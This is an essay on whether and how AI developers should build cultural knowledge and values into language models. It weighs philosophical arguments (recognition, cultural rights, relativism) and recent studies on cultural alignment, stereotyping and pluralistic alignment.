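If a model answered every practical question from Lagos correctly but described the city as little more than traffic and trade, people from Lagos could reasonably object to the description. Charles Taylor gave the best-known philosophical account of what is wrong with such descriptions in "The Politics of Recognition" (1992).

Taylor argues that people form their identity partly through how others see them. If society demeans or ignores their group, they may come to see themselves the same way. This can do them real damage, so recognition is a human need and not merely a courtesy. The argument applied to AI is that models now supply many of the descriptions people read about themselves and others, so developers should make those descriptions full and fair.

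The argument's weak point is its claim about damage, since there is hardly any evidence that AI models cause it. The argument could instead rest on the idea that a demeaning description is an insult whether or not anyone believes it. That is plausible, but an insult is a smaller wrong than the lasting damage Taylor had in mind. The insult argument also doesn't cover omission very well, since few people in Central Asia will ever learn that a travel assistant left them out.

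It is also doubtful whether a program can recognize anybody in Taylor's sense, since he is mainly concerned with the regard of other people and a chatbot is not a person. A model is easier to compare with a schoolbook, which cannot respect or despise its readers but shows them what somebody thought worth including. Taylor also discusses what schools and universities should teach.

Taylor also limits what a group can demand. He thinks a culture that has given meaning to many people's lives over a long time deserves the presumption that it has something valuable to offer, but judging whether it does requires study. He considers praising a culture on demand condescending. Positive stock phrases such as the "rich flavors and spices" in the AI-assisted account of biryani would therefore not count as recognition.

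### Culture as a source of options

In *Liberalism, Community, and Culture* (1989) and *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), Will Kymlicka gives a different reason for protecting cultures, based on individual freedom. He argues that to be free, people need options and an understanding of what makes an option worth choosing. They get both from their culture, through its language and history. Access to one's culture is therefore a condition of freedom, and a minority that risks losing this access because of the majority's decisions may be entitled to special protection, such as schools in its own language.

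Many Thai men become monks for a few weeks or months, often before they marry or start a career. If a young Thai man asks a model how to spend the time before his first job and it suggests only travel, courses and internships, he can still enter a monastery, but he has to think of it himself. If he then mentioned the idea, the model might treat a respected custom as an odd gap in his CV.

Taylor and Kymlicka were mainly writing about states. Metcalfe (2000), in *Are Cultural Rights Human Rights?*, describes the debate over special cultural rights as one about what liberals should include in a theory of justice for multicultural societies. Unlike a chatbot company, a state can force people to obey and acts in the name of all its citizens. It is also harder to leave than a chatbot service, which a dissatisfied customer can cancel.

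Kymlicka points out that a state cannot be neutral about culture in the way it can be about religion, because it has to run its schools and courts in some language. This part of his argument also applies to AI models, which cannot avoid cultural defaults. It shows that the developer has made a choice and can be asked to justify it, but not that the developer has to keep anyone's culture going.

Taylor's concern carries over more easily. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social and Political Recognition* distinguishes theories of recognition, which treat justice as giving people the recognition they are due, from multicultural politics, which demands rights for particular groups. A company, like a newspaper, can wrong people by demeaning them even if it owes their group no special rights.

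The case for a stronger duty depends on who uses the model. If a public school uses a chatbot to teach history, the state's duties to minorities apply to those lessons, and the school should choose a model that meets them. Even then, people disagree about how much the state owes. Alan Patten's *Cultural Success* considers whether people have a right to their culture's success or only rights that serve that aim. No school or company could guarantee that a language will flourish.

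### Living from many cultures

Jeremy Waldron, in *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative* (1992), accepts that people need options that have meaning for them and that this meaning comes from culture, but he denies that it has to come from a single culture. A person of Irish descent in San Francisco can learn Spanish, practise Buddhist meditation and listen to Verdi without losing their sense of who they are. He writes that communities "do not come ready-packaged" and that loyalty to them can include old hatreds as well as traditions.

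Kymlicka replies that the person in San Francisco has not really left their culture. English-speaking American society has absorbed ideas from all over the world, and its members explore them in English. The reply is partly persuasive, because a Navajo speaker whose language was disappearing would not be in the same position. But in making it, Kymlicka also concedes that a culture can remain a source of options while its content changes, so protecting people's access to it does not require preserving its customs.

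Waldron's view is an objection to AI models assigning users a culture and answering accordingly, but not to broad cultural coverage, since a person who builds a life from many cultures needs a model that covers all of them well. A model with mostly American defaults is not cosmopolitan in his sense.

Plum, Lutgen and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning*, use Luxembourg as an example of a place where cultural reasoning matters every day. The law is in French, many families speak Luxembourgish at home, others speak Portuguese, and large numbers of workers cross the border from France, Germany and Belgium. They argue that a model should be able to work out which norms apply in a situation and reconcile them when several do, which would take more than a table of facts about "Luxembourg culture".

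### The right to take part in cultural life

Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights gives everyone the right to take part in cultural life. *Artificial intelligence and creativity* (Xanthaki, 2025) applies this right to AI. It is a report to the UN General Assembly (A/80/278) by the Special Rapporteur in the field of cultural rights, an independent expert.

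She starts from the claim that people take part in cultural life by creating, sharing and enjoying things, including in their own language. AI systems now influence which works and languages people encounter, and their training data leave out or distort the cultures of minorities and Indigenous peoples. States have to protect human rights against companies as well as their own officials. She concludes that nobody should develop AI tools without considering cultural diversity, and that there should be penalties for failing to do so.

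Taking part in a culture means more than getting information about it. A folk singer takes part by singing. If a model learns to imitate her songs convincingly, it covers her culture better, but she may lose work. Xanthaki insists that AI should serve human creativity and not replace it. She approves of the streaming service TV5MondePlus, which uses AI to promote works that viewers might otherwise overlook, and of a project at Mila, a Quebec research institute, that documents Indigenous languages to the extent that their communities agree.

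So the right supports adding content only under certain conditions. Xanthaki warns that collecting more data about marginalized groups without their consent can take away their control over how others portray them. She wants these groups to help develop the data sets, and Indigenous peoples to give free, prior and informed consent. A developer that scraped every available page in Māori to improve its service would be acting against her recommendations.

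The argument is also limited because the covenant places duties on states rather than companies, and the United States, where many of the largest developers are based, has signed but not ratified it. The UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights give companies their own responsibility to identify, prevent and account for their effects on human rights, but the principles are not legally binding. Xanthaki therefore addresses her recommendations to governments.

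Some of her factual claims are better supported than others. Many come from the 86 replies to her questionnaire, and some of those replies came from publishers and performers' unions with an obvious interest in the outcome. Her claim that AI promotes cultural homogenization goes further than the experiments on writing support.

### Diversity as a benefit to everyone

According to the argument from diversity, people benefit from knowing how others live because they can borrow good ideas and see that their own customs are not the only possible ones. For example, a non-Jewish Canadian who does not know what to say to a grieving friend might learn from the Jewish custom of shiva, in which visitors traditionally wait for the mourner to speak first. If a model never mentioned this custom, she would suffer no injustice, but she would be worse off. People who rely on models will miss such benefits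 if the models leave out most of the world's customs. Developers therefore have a reason to include these customs for the sake of outsiders as well as members.

*Tribalism and the Myth of the Framework*, which applies the philosopher Karl Popper's ideas to the politics of cultural identity, argues that knowing about other societies' customs has enabled people to think critically about their own. Xanthaki similarly argues that people who encounter a narrower range of works in the arts become less able to compare them and so less free to choose. There is some demand for such knowledge, since 63% of Cohere's respondents answered 3 or more out of 5 when asked whether they use AI to understand other cultures.

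The argument from diversity can conflict with equal service. In one sense, a model serves a Norwegian best by assuming Norwegian customs in every answer. If all models did this for all users, people would rarely hear of customs other than their own, even though the models could describe many others. Diversity calls for occasionally suggesting customs from elsewhere, which some users would enjoy and others would find irrelevant, for example when planning a funeral.

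The benefit of cultural diversity is also spread thinly over people who never asked for it, so a company has little commercial reason to pay for it. Diversity is therefore a better argument for public funding of language data than for a duty on each developer. It also doesn't oblige a community to stay distinctive. If young people in a village prefer weddings in the style of the capital, they have no reason to choose differently just because curious outsiders would lose something.

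### Describing values and adopting them

All of these arguments support teaching models accurate facts about customs and some command of local manners, though the argument from cultural rights does so only with consent. They give much less support to adding values, and the least to adding restricted knowledge.

| Argument | Facts and manner of expression | Values | Restricted knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
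| Equal service | Strong support | Describe them when they affect the user's situation | Little support, because the model cannot check who is asking |
| Recognition and options | Support for full and fair descriptions | Explain why members hold them, and present them as options | No support against the community's wishes |
| Right to take part | Support if the community participates | Help people express their own | Only with the community's consent |
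| Diversity | Support, including for outsiders | Present several views side by side | Some support, but a weak claim against the community's |

A model can serve people from different cultures equally well by describing their values accurately, without adopting those values. Suppose most Nigerians think that parents should have a say in a marriage. Advice to a Nigerian user about an arranged marriage is worse if it overlooks something the user cares about, or fails to mention that the family may cut off its support. But it isn't worse merely because it differs from the national average, and the user may be asking because they disagree with their family. A good answer needs accurate information about what the parents are likely to think and do, but it doesn't have to take their side.

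Kymlicka's argument also supports including dissenting views, because he wants people to be able to question and revise the customs they grew up with. A model that presented obedience to parents as the only Nigerian view would give them fewer options. It would also be inaccurate, since Nigerians disagree about this. Anyone who values diversity has the same reason to include the dissenters.

Outsiders and community members have different interests in restricted knowledge, such as a secret ceremonial story. An outsider might learn a great deal from the story, and a scholar might call its absence a gap in the model. But its value to the community may depend on who tells it and when, and a model that recited it to anyone who asked would damage what the outsider wanted to learn about.

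## Reasons to leave culture out or to limit it

In January 2025, 28 people from computer science, anthropology, music, history and other fields met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. One of their working groups, with 11 members, questioned whether developers can add cultural content to AI models without spoiling it, which most arguments for adding it assume. The group discussed how to encode culture, which means putting it into data or another form that an AI system can use, and whether anyone should.

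*Towards a Multidisciplinary Vision for Culturally Inclusive Generative AI* (Biega, Born and colleagues, 2025) reports that some members wanted more data, to capture the full range of cultural expression, while others thought it more important to add context and expert knowledge. Members also disagreed about whether better data would be enough or whether developers also had to change how they design and test models.

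The group wanted guidelines on what developers should not encode, though neither dispute was about leaving culture out altogether. One member, Emanuel Moss of Intel, questioned whether culture could be encoded at all, arguing at the seminar that no individual contains a whole culture and no simple rules describe one. He also warned of the risks of storing culture in corporate databases.

### Meaning that data leave out

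Moss's doubt has a long history in anthropology. Geertz (1973), in *The Interpretation of Cultures*, explains it with an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Two boys each rapidly close their right eyelid. One has a twitch, and the other is secretly signalling to a friend with a wink. A third boy mocks the wink by copying it clumsily. A camera would record the same movement all three times. Only a thick description can distinguish the boys, because a wink gets its meaning from a code that the people around them share.

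Geertz describes an incident in Morocco in 1912. Robbers attacked a Jewish trader named Cohen and killed two of his visitors. Local custom entitled Cohen to compensation, so he went with a sheikh and a party of armed men to the robbers' tribe and came back with 500 sheep. The French officers in charge of the area accused him of spying for rebels, jailed him and took the sheep. A record that a man came home with 500 sheep would be accurate, but it would not explain his actions or the officers'.

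Clifford Geertz held that culture lies in the meanings people give to behavior, such as the meaning that makes a wink different from a twitch. If he is right, a model trained on text mostly learns the behavior without its meaning. Geertz rejected the idea that an anthropologist could write down rules that would let an outsider pass for a native. He also doubted that computer engineering would "enable us to understand men without knowing them".

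Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, apply his argument to language models. They compare culture to a fractal, a shape that shows more detail however closely one looks, so a developer who keeps collecting cultural facts will never finish. They want models to produce "thick outputs", which reflect things like respect, hierarchy and what a speaker leaves unsaid. This has three necessary conditions:

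- The model has a representation of a particular cultural context, limited to its intended use.
- It can express several layers of meaning.
- Its answer responds to the context and intent in the user's prompt.

Orlowski and colleagues conclude that cultural alignment is a property of single exchanges and not of models. That is too strong if it means that models can't be compared. A doctor's explanation succeeds or fails with each patient, yet some doctors explain things better than others. The last condition is also hard to meet when users give few clues, as people asking about their own country often do. But they still propose encoding culture, within limits. They accept that a model will distort a culture as a flat map distorts the globe, and they want it to handle social situations about as well as people do.

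Geertz's own work also contains a reply to the objection. He thought that meanings are public, since a wink works only if other people know the code. He put such meanings into writing in his account of Cohen's sheep, so a model can learn from it. He considered all such accounts incomplete, including his own, but didn't think this excused careless ones. He quotes the economist Robert Solow, who compared that kind of excuse to operating in a sewer because no room is perfectly sterile.

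A thin account of a culture may also be better than none. A guest who knows only that people bring cash to a wedding will still know to bring cash. The evidence is more mixed for values. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) gave models survey questions with and without an instruction naming a country's culture, and measured how far their answers were from that country's. In the table, a smaller number means a closer match.

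| Country | DeepSeek V3.1, no country named | DeepSeek V3.1, country named | GPT-5, no country named | GPT-5, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 258 | 180 | 237 | 181 |
| France | 153 | 209 | 205 | 159 |
| India | 168 | 81 | 187 | 128 |
| Iran | 154 | 126 | 202 | 203 |
| Japan | 252 | 98 | 255 | 253 |
| United States | 52 | 98 | 87 | 83 |

Naming a country in the instruction brought the models' answers closer to that country's in nine of the twelve cases, though two of those gains were tiny. The models may have represented some countries only vaguely. For example, GPT-5's answers were much closer to China's when the instruction named Iran (a distance of 84) than when it named China (181).

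### Turning a living practice into a stereotype

A thin description of a culture does more damage when people treat it as a fixed set of traits that all members share, which is called essentialism. The philosopher Uma Narayan calls this the "package picture" because it treats cultures as packages sealed off from each other. Narayan argues in *Undoing the ‘package picture’ of cultures* (2004) that people draw the boundaries between cultures, often for political reasons. For example, the label "Indian culture" is connected to Britain uniting many territories under one government.

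Members of a culture can also promote stereotypes of it. British colonists called Indian culture spiritual to suggest that Indians were not ready to govern themselves. Many Indian nationalists accepted the description and used it to claim that their culture was superior. So a developer can't rule out essentialism just by checking a description with members of the culture.

Which insiders the developer asks also matters. Narayan describes "selective labelling", in which powerful members present the changes they like as consistent with tradition and the changes they dislike as betrayal. In Sierra Leone, people gave up almost all the elaborate rites and training that used to come before female circumcision because they no longer had the time or money, but many still defended the cutting as a way of preserving tradition. A data set built from such statements would not show how much the tradition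 had already changed.

Outdated data can misrepresent a culture even when no one intends to mislead. *Theories of Culture Revisited*, an anthropologist's essay, describes a Solomon Islands where Bob Marley dreadlocks and kung fu videos are part of contemporary culture. A model that described only ancestral customs there would leave out what people do today.

In *Culture is Not Trivia*, Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) make the more specific objection that data sets of cultural "facts" collected from online discussions record what people believe about a group and miss any habit that nobody comments on. In their example, a woman from the American Midwest who asks for a "pop" shows where she is from, perhaps without meaning to, while a post saying that Midwesterners say "pop" instead of "soda" is evidence of what people believe about Midwesterners.

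A reputation can outlast the way of life that produced it. People describe "authentic" residents of Pittsburgh as unpretentious, hospitable and fond of sports, an image that comes from the city's industrial, immigrant working class. Many Pittsburgh residents now work in health care or higher education.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that such data sets can teach a model only stereotypes. They use a linguist's definition, which counts any form of speech that people talk about as a stereotype, whether or not what they say is true. Their argument applies only to text about cultures, and pretraining data also include many posts by people who ask for a pop without remarking on the word.

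The same behaviour can also mean different things on different occasions. Zhou and colleagues cite a study of Asian American high school students who sometimes put on a "foreign" way of speaking, which could be accommodation when they spoke with immigrant parents and mockery when they spoke with classmates. Mwesigwa (2025) therefore proposes that researchers begin by asking "when is culture?" instead of "what is culture?" A Nigerian who needs a spreadsheet formula probably has no use for Nigerian customs, but may want help with them when writing to a grieving uncle.

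Mwesigwa doesn't say how a model could tell when culture matters, but he gives a reason to think that people can explain customs to outsiders. He follows the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu, who held that all humans share some concern for others and basic abilities, such as learning from examples. People from different cultures could not communicate if they had nothing in common.

Leaving cultural content out doesn't prevent stereotypes either. Plum and colleagues cite a finding that even language models built for Arabic favour names and things associated with Western culture, which leads to inappropriate or stereotyped text about Arab settings.

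Developers can also describe a culture without essentialism. Patten (2011) argues in *Rethinking Culture* that people share a culture when the same conditions have formed them, whatever they now believe. Two sisters who went to the same schools and heard the same sermons may disagree about God and marriage and still share a culture. On this view, a developer should include material on those schools and sermons, and on the different ways people have responded to them, with dates. The account gives a model no basis for inferring what either sister thinks from where she grew up.

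Zhou and colleagues' remedy is localization, which means adapting a particular product to a specified audience. For a health chatbot, patients' medical knowledge may matter more than their nationality. A general-purpose model has no specified audience, but the hospitals and companies that build on it do, which is a reason to leave some cultural adaptation to them.

### Assigning people an identity

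Even an accurate description of a culture is a problem if the model applies it to the wrong person. At the Dagstuhl seminar, Alice Oh, who worked on the BLEnD test of everyday cultural knowledge, gave the example of a Korean annotator who may draw on her heritage, her years in the United States and her work in an international field. A description of any single country's culture would not fit her well.

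Models nevertheless make guesses about users. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) tested conversations in which a user talks about stereotypically male or female interests, such as designing clothes. In every model it tested, stereotypes led to assumptions about the user's gender that contradicted what the user had explicitly said. Names can have a similar effect. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) cites research in which models linked people's names to cultural attributes, with especially strong biases for Korean, Indian and Russian culture.

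Suppose a man who has left Islam asks how to arrange his father's funeral, and the model assumes from his name that he is a believer. Advice on Muslim funerals may still be useful, since his relatives may want one, but the model would be wrong to tell him what his faith requires of him. If the model doesn't mention its assumption, he may not know why he got that answer and can't easily correct the mistake.

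A model that correctly guesses a user's background may still not give a better answer. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) gave models a conversation with clues about the user's background, then a question whose best answer depended on that background. The models could often work out the background but failed to use it. The test defines a user's background as the one country that best fits the clues, so it has no right answer for someone like Oh's annotator.

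A developer can tell a model not to guess a user's culture. *NORMCRAFT* (2026), a method in which one model supplies cultural knowledge to another, includes the instruction "Do not infer cultural identities from names or language." But a strict ban can make answers worse. In the Portuguese test described earlier, models did badly partly because they did not treat questions in European Portuguese as questions about Portugal. Guessing is reasonable when a mistake would be obvious and harmless, as with a question about local soup.

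When more is at stake, the model can ask a question, often better about the situation than about the user's identity. Asking "Will there be a religious service?" lets it help the man without making him say what he believes. But too many questions would be tiresome, and some people will not want to tell a company anything about their family's religion.

### Surveillance and unpaid work

Adding context to cultural data usually means collecting more private information. To learn how families in a town comfort one another after a death, a developer would want to know who wrote to whom, what they left unsaid and how the bereaved responded. Anthropologists learn such things by living with people, usually for one to three years according to *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026). Schmer-Galunder also points out that anthropologists developed many of their main concepts while serving colonial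 administrations, which wanted to classify the peoples they ruled. Outsiders can use detailed knowledge of a community to control it as well as to serve it.

The Dagstuhl working group worried about how to produce more data without monitoring contributors more closely. It also didn't want the burden of finding a model's mistakes to fall on the people most likely to be harmed by them. Using existing or machine-written data would avoid some of these problems, but such data become less accurate as customs change. Another group at the seminar wanted the work to raise data contributors' incomes.

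Paying contributors addresses the complaint about unpaid work but not the one about surveillance. Developers could reduce the need for new data by using novels, local newspapers and published ethnographies with permission. They could also collect only what a particular product requires.

Including cultural content may endanger some groups. A persecuted religious minority, for example, might be at risk if a model could explain how its members recognize one another. Paying the contributors well would not remove the danger, and a more accurate description would increase it.

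### Values as fixed targets

In *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025) argue that comparing a model's answers with a survey misses how the values it expresses depend on the conversation. They gave GPT-4o 72 two-choice questions and told it to respond as someone from the United States, China, Japan or India would. In one format it gave only the number of its choice, and in another it explained its reasoning first. In the third it wrote a longer text, such as an editorial or a reply to a journalist, and GPT-4 judged which side it had taken.

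Similarity to real survey answers differed only modestly between formats. Across the four countries, the scores were 0.58–0.66 for numbers alone, 0.63–0.71 with reasoning and 0.62–0.70 for the longer texts, with higher scores meaning a closer match. The confidence intervals for the three formats overlap in every country. These results only weakly support the claim that the format "fundamentally" shapes cultural alignment.

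The two formats differed more clearly in how often the model took a side. When it answered only with numbers, fewer than 2% of its answers were unclassifiable, compared with 29–40% of its longer texts. The researchers discarded unclassifiable responses before calculating similarity, so the scores for longer texts leave out about a third of what the model wrote. An editorial that presents both sides may suit a divided country, but it doesn't raise the model's score in a survey comparison.

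The study covers one model, which is now old, and the researchers chose the formats. It is still a reason to test a model in the situations where people will use it. Bravansky and colleagues propose finding out which values matter to people in each use, such as therapy or teaching, and letting users shape how the model applies them.

Schmer-Galunder objects to treating values as targets in any form. She uses Geertz's study of cockfights in Bali, where men bet large sums at even odds on a bird that was visibly outmatched. The bets made no sense as a way to win money, but the men were showing loyalty to their allies and protecting their standing. A system that inferred their values from the bets alone would get them wrong. She adds that more of a value isn't always better, since courage is not maximum willingness to take risks. Some things also change when people pursue them for a measurable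 result, as when someone keeps up a friendship only because it is useful.

Her objection applies well to rewarding a model for matching a survey average. If most people in a country say that obedience is important, a model trained toward that answer might side with parents in every family dispute, which few of those people would want. The objection does not apply to including local newspapers or ethnographies in the pretraining data, because nobody scores the model's values at that stage.

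The objection also counts against the rewards that models already get in post-training for some answers on family and marriage over others.

### Stating a standpoint and marking the gaps

A developer that can't give its model a complete or neutral view could be open about the view the model has. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) argues that a model's position should be "articulated and owned". It takes the idea from positionality statements, in which researchers explain how their own background may affect their work. According to the paper, most models' positions are obscure, partly because of a pretence of objectivity and partly because developers disclose so little.

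The Dagstuhl group also discussed models that indicate their own standpoint. In an answer about an arranged marriage, for instance, a model could say that it has treated the decision as the user's own and that many families would start from what relatives owe one another. Otherwise, readers might not notice that the answer assumes the decision is the user's. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* reports patterns linked to nationality inside a small model as it wrote academic text, and warns that a student could not detect them by reading the text. The study has not yet tested whether those patterns affect the writing.

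A model's account of its standpoint comes from the same training as its other answers, so it may be wrong, and a label such as "Western" would be too vague to help. Disclosure may also fail to protect people. In the autocomplete experiments, a warning about bias did not stop the suggestions from shifting opinions. Developers can inform users more reliably by publishing the languages in their training data, the rules they wrote and the countries their raters came from. Outsiders could then compare this information with the model's behaviour.

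Datasets can also include notes on what is missing. At Dagstuhl, Huma Gupta of MIT presented a "Library of Missing Metadata", inspired by the work of Mimi Onuoha. Metadata are the labels attached to an item, such as its date and place. Gupta wants to add a layer that allows for changing interpretations. A museum photograph labelled "tribal dance" could carry a note that a colonial officer chose the label, that the dancers' descendants use another name and that nobody recorded what the women were singing. Some participants planned to develop the idea and considered hosting the notes on Wikimedia's platforms.

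With such notes, a model might respond that the sources do not record the women's songs instead of inventing something typical. This would work only if developers kept the notes attached during training and the model learned to use them. The gains that Sahu and colleagues got from tagged training examples are mildly encouraging, but their tags described what a text contained, not what it lacked. Nobody can note a gap they don't know about. A community may also want a gap to remain, so marking one should not count as an invitation to fill it.

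### Which objections rule out all encoding

People learn about other societies from ethnographies and novels, which counts against the claim that nobody can understand a way of life without living it. If that claim were true, it would rule out every attempt to encode culture. Schmer-Galunder argues more narrowly against using values as scores to maximize, which leaves developers free to describe what people value.

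The objections about stereotypes, wrong guesses and shifting answers apply to bad methods: undated lists of national traits, unstated assumptions based on a person's name, and survey averages used as the test of success. They are not reasons to prefer a model with no added cultural content, because that model will still stereotype people and guess who they are.

Surveillance differs from the other problems because better methods can make it worse. A community that is safer when outsiders know little about it has good reason to refuse even a careful project that pays well. This justifies leaving out particular material about particular groups, but not general cultural knowledge, such as what weddings in Lagos are like.

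## When cultural values conflict

Suppose a woman in Uganda tells a chatbot that her younger brother is gay and that their parents want him out of the house. She asks how she should treat him. Ugandan law makes same-sex relations a crime, and most people she knows think they are wrong.

Many people live in societies like hers. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, cite surveys in which majorities reject homosexuality across much of the Middle East, North Africa and sub-Saharan Africa. They estimate that well over two billion adults live in countries with such majorities, a figure that apparently includes those who disagree with the majority. Jeripity Venkata's audit found that models' advice leans individualist, so a developer who wanted a model to side with the parents would probably have to change its advice deliberately.

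### Four possible answers

The table shows four policies a developer could adopt, with an invented example of what the sister might get under each.

| Policy | Answer to the sister |
|---|---|
| Match the local majority | Urge him to change, and support your parents if he refuses |
| Present the range of reasonable views | Some families cut contact, some stay close but avoid the subject, and some accept the relationship; here are their reasons |
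| Let the user choose a perspective | What your pastor might say, or what a gay Ugandan might say, depending on which you ask for |
| Keep to a value floor | Here is how to talk to him and your parents; he is not ill, and nobody should hurt him |

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways for a model to represent people who disagree. A model has distributional pluralism if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population does:

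P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

Here x is the question, y is an answer and g is the population. P_M is the answer's share of the model's responses, and P_H is its share of people's answers. If 90% of Ugandans would tell the sister to side with her parents and 10% would tell her to stand by her brother, such a model would tell her to stand by him in 10% of conversations, while a model that matched the majority would never do so.

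Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a survey but is a strange way to give advice, because the sister asks once and gets an answer chosen effectively at random. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that a common opinion can be harmful, and that for many open-ended questions there may be no data on how often people would give each answer.

Overton pluralism means giving all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it or a significant part of the population would agree with it. Developers may then remove some answers for reasons such as safety. Under this definition, "throw him out" is a reasonable answer in Uganda unless the developer removes it.

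The definition also does not specify whose agreement counts. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a review of 70 works, found four papers on Overton pluralism that met its criteria, none of which set the range of views by country or social group. A model can be trained to give several views, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to do this with a single small model. But listing views can make a weak position look as well supported as a strong one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, though the sister might take a figure of 90% as a recommendation.

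A steerable model can answer from a specified perspective, such as that of a culture, a school of thought or a single value. Improving cultural alignment is a popular use of steering, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*. If the sister asks what her pastor would say, she knows that the answer represents his view. The developer still has to decide which perspectives to allow, and a broad label such as "Ugandan" makes stereotypes more likely.

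Steering can also fail without the user noticing. In *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) measured how well 16 models could take on requested values. They also gave a 2023 version of ChatGPT the opening of a Wikipedia article on a music genre, such as jazz or gospel, before each question of a values questionnaire. The genre significantly affected nine of the ten personal values the model expressed. Newer models may be steadier, but a developer should check that the chosen perspective lasts through a conversation.

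A value floor is a minimum set of standards that a model follows regardless of local norms. Developers can combine it with any of the other policies. Sorensen and colleagues already allow developers to exclude some answers and perspectives, so the main disagreement is over what the floor should contain and what could justify it.

### Does disagreement show that no answer is better?

One might argue against any floor on the ground that right and wrong are simply different in Uganda. Philosophers distinguish three claims that this could mean:

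- **Descriptive relativism:** moral disagreements between societies are deep and widespread, and much more significant than any agreement. This is how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* defines it.
- **Metaethical relativism:** there is no single true or most justified morality, in the words of Wong (1998), in *Moral relativism*.
- **Normative relativism:** it is wrong to judge or interfere with people who have adopted a different morality.

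Surveys can support descriptive relativism, but they can't prove metaethical relativism, because people also disagree about questions that have a correct answer, as they once did about whether the earth moves. An argument from disagreement to metaethical relativism needs a further premise, such as that moral disagreements would persist even if everyone knew the facts and reasoned well.

Some disagreements probably would not persist. The belief that homosexuality is an illness is a factual mistake, and people who gave it up might also change their moral view. Wong (1998) adds in *Descriptive relativism* that societies may apply the same values under different conditions. The Ugandan parents may fear that their son will be arrested, or that he will have no children to look after him in old age. Parents in Norway who accept a gay son also care about his safety, but have less reason for these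 fears.

Relativists reply that such explanations do not cover every case. People who agree on the facts still disagree about eating animals, or about sacrificing one innocent person to save a hundred. This makes the missing premise more plausible but does not prove it, because people may also keep disagreeing when a question is hard.

Even if metaethical relativism were true, it wouldn't imply that a model should match the majority. If no morality is better founded than another, the rule against interfering is no better founded than any other moral rule. The brother and his parents also live in the same country, and relativism does not determine whose morality the model should follow.

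A developer who rejects relativism still has to decide which values are better founded, and may judge wrongly. Kazeev and Phan try to reduce this risk by setting minimum standards that can be checked against something other than opinion.

### Competence within limits

Kazeev, of the National University of Singapore, and Phan, of the online retailer Shopee, argue that developers should not align AI with people's aggregated preferences, even if developers could measure those preferences perfectly. People say they want honest and accurate answers, but they tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. People's values can also keep bad institutions going. If most employers hire relatives, a model that helps users adapt to local hiring will help the practice continue.

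The evidence cited includes a survey in which about nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that getting a job through *wasta*, or personal connections, was common. But people can think a practice is common without approving of it, and many of the respondents may resent it. A better example is the cited finding that fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe on duty was never justifiable.

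They propose that a model should aim to be as competent as possible within three constraints:

| Part of the floor | What it requires | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Competence (the aim) | Solve the user's actual problem | Results, such as whether a treatment worked |
| Accuracy (constraint) | Get the facts right | Forecasting scores and tests of whether confidence matches accuracy |
| Honesty (constraint) | Do not mislead the user to win approval | Compare the confidence a model expresses with its internal probabilities |
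| Lawfulness (constraint) | Do not help with bribery, fabricated evidence or similar abuses | Measures of how predictably and impartially rules apply |

A constraint differs from a competing goal because no gain in competence can justify breaking it, so a model that can't help within its constraints refuses. For example, it may write a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial. It also may not exaggerate a treatment's chances of success to keep a patient on it, even if this would improve the patient's health.

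The law can conflict with honesty. The European "right to be forgotten" requires search engines to leave out some results about a person. Kazeev and Phan would let a model comply with such a rule as narrowly as possible and disclose the omission where the law allows. If a law instead required the model to state a falsehood, the model should decline to discuss the subject. If the law doesn't allow that, the developer has to obey or leave the market.

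Above the floor, they want a lot of variation. A model should adapt its language, formality and assumptions about things like holidays and diet to the user, and adapt its recommendations where values legitimately differ, as between individualism and collectivism or economic growth and conservation. They consider it incompetent to give career advice that ignores a user's duties to family. For legitimate disagreements they favour Overton pluralism, in which the model presents the range of reasonable answers.

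Their floor protects the brother less than it seems to. It requires accuracy, so the model cannot call him ill. But if the police enforce the law against gay sex evenly, the law is predictable and impartial, and so meets Kazeev and Phan's standard for the rule of law. They say they do not require obedience to every statute and that unjust laws are a separate problem, but when they return to that problem, they discuss only laws about what a model must say or omit. If the sister asks how to keep her brother from being arrested, the floor does not clearly determine what the model should tell her.

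The problem also affects other cases the floor is meant to cover, such as caste segregation and domestic violence. By the paper's criterion, a disagreement is legitimate if both sides are compatible with the floor and no external benchmark shows that one side is right. Yet the paper says that values such as gender roles have no external benchmark. It could appeal to results, since violence injures people, but it lets the user's goal determine which results count. It mentions that separate safety limits on harmful answers would remain. Those limits would provide much of the brother's protection, but the paper doesn't say how to justify them to a society that rejects them.

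### Whether the floor is itself cultural

Kazeev and Phan reply to six objections. One is that companies will not adopt a floor if users prefer flattery. They answer that the same companies already treat flattery as a defect, and that the harm it does may eventually change what the market rewards, though this is more a hope than a solution. Another objection is that only aggregated preferences are democratic. They point out that majorities have often supported discrimination, and that ratings reflect whichever people the company had the budget to reach.

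International principles and the EU's AI Act call for AI that serves human values, but Kazeev and Phan do not think this obliges a model to copy public opinion. Critics might also object that Kazeev and Phan blame too much of poor countries' trouble on bad institutions and too little on geography or ideas. They respond that their argument requires only that values and circumstances reinforce each other.

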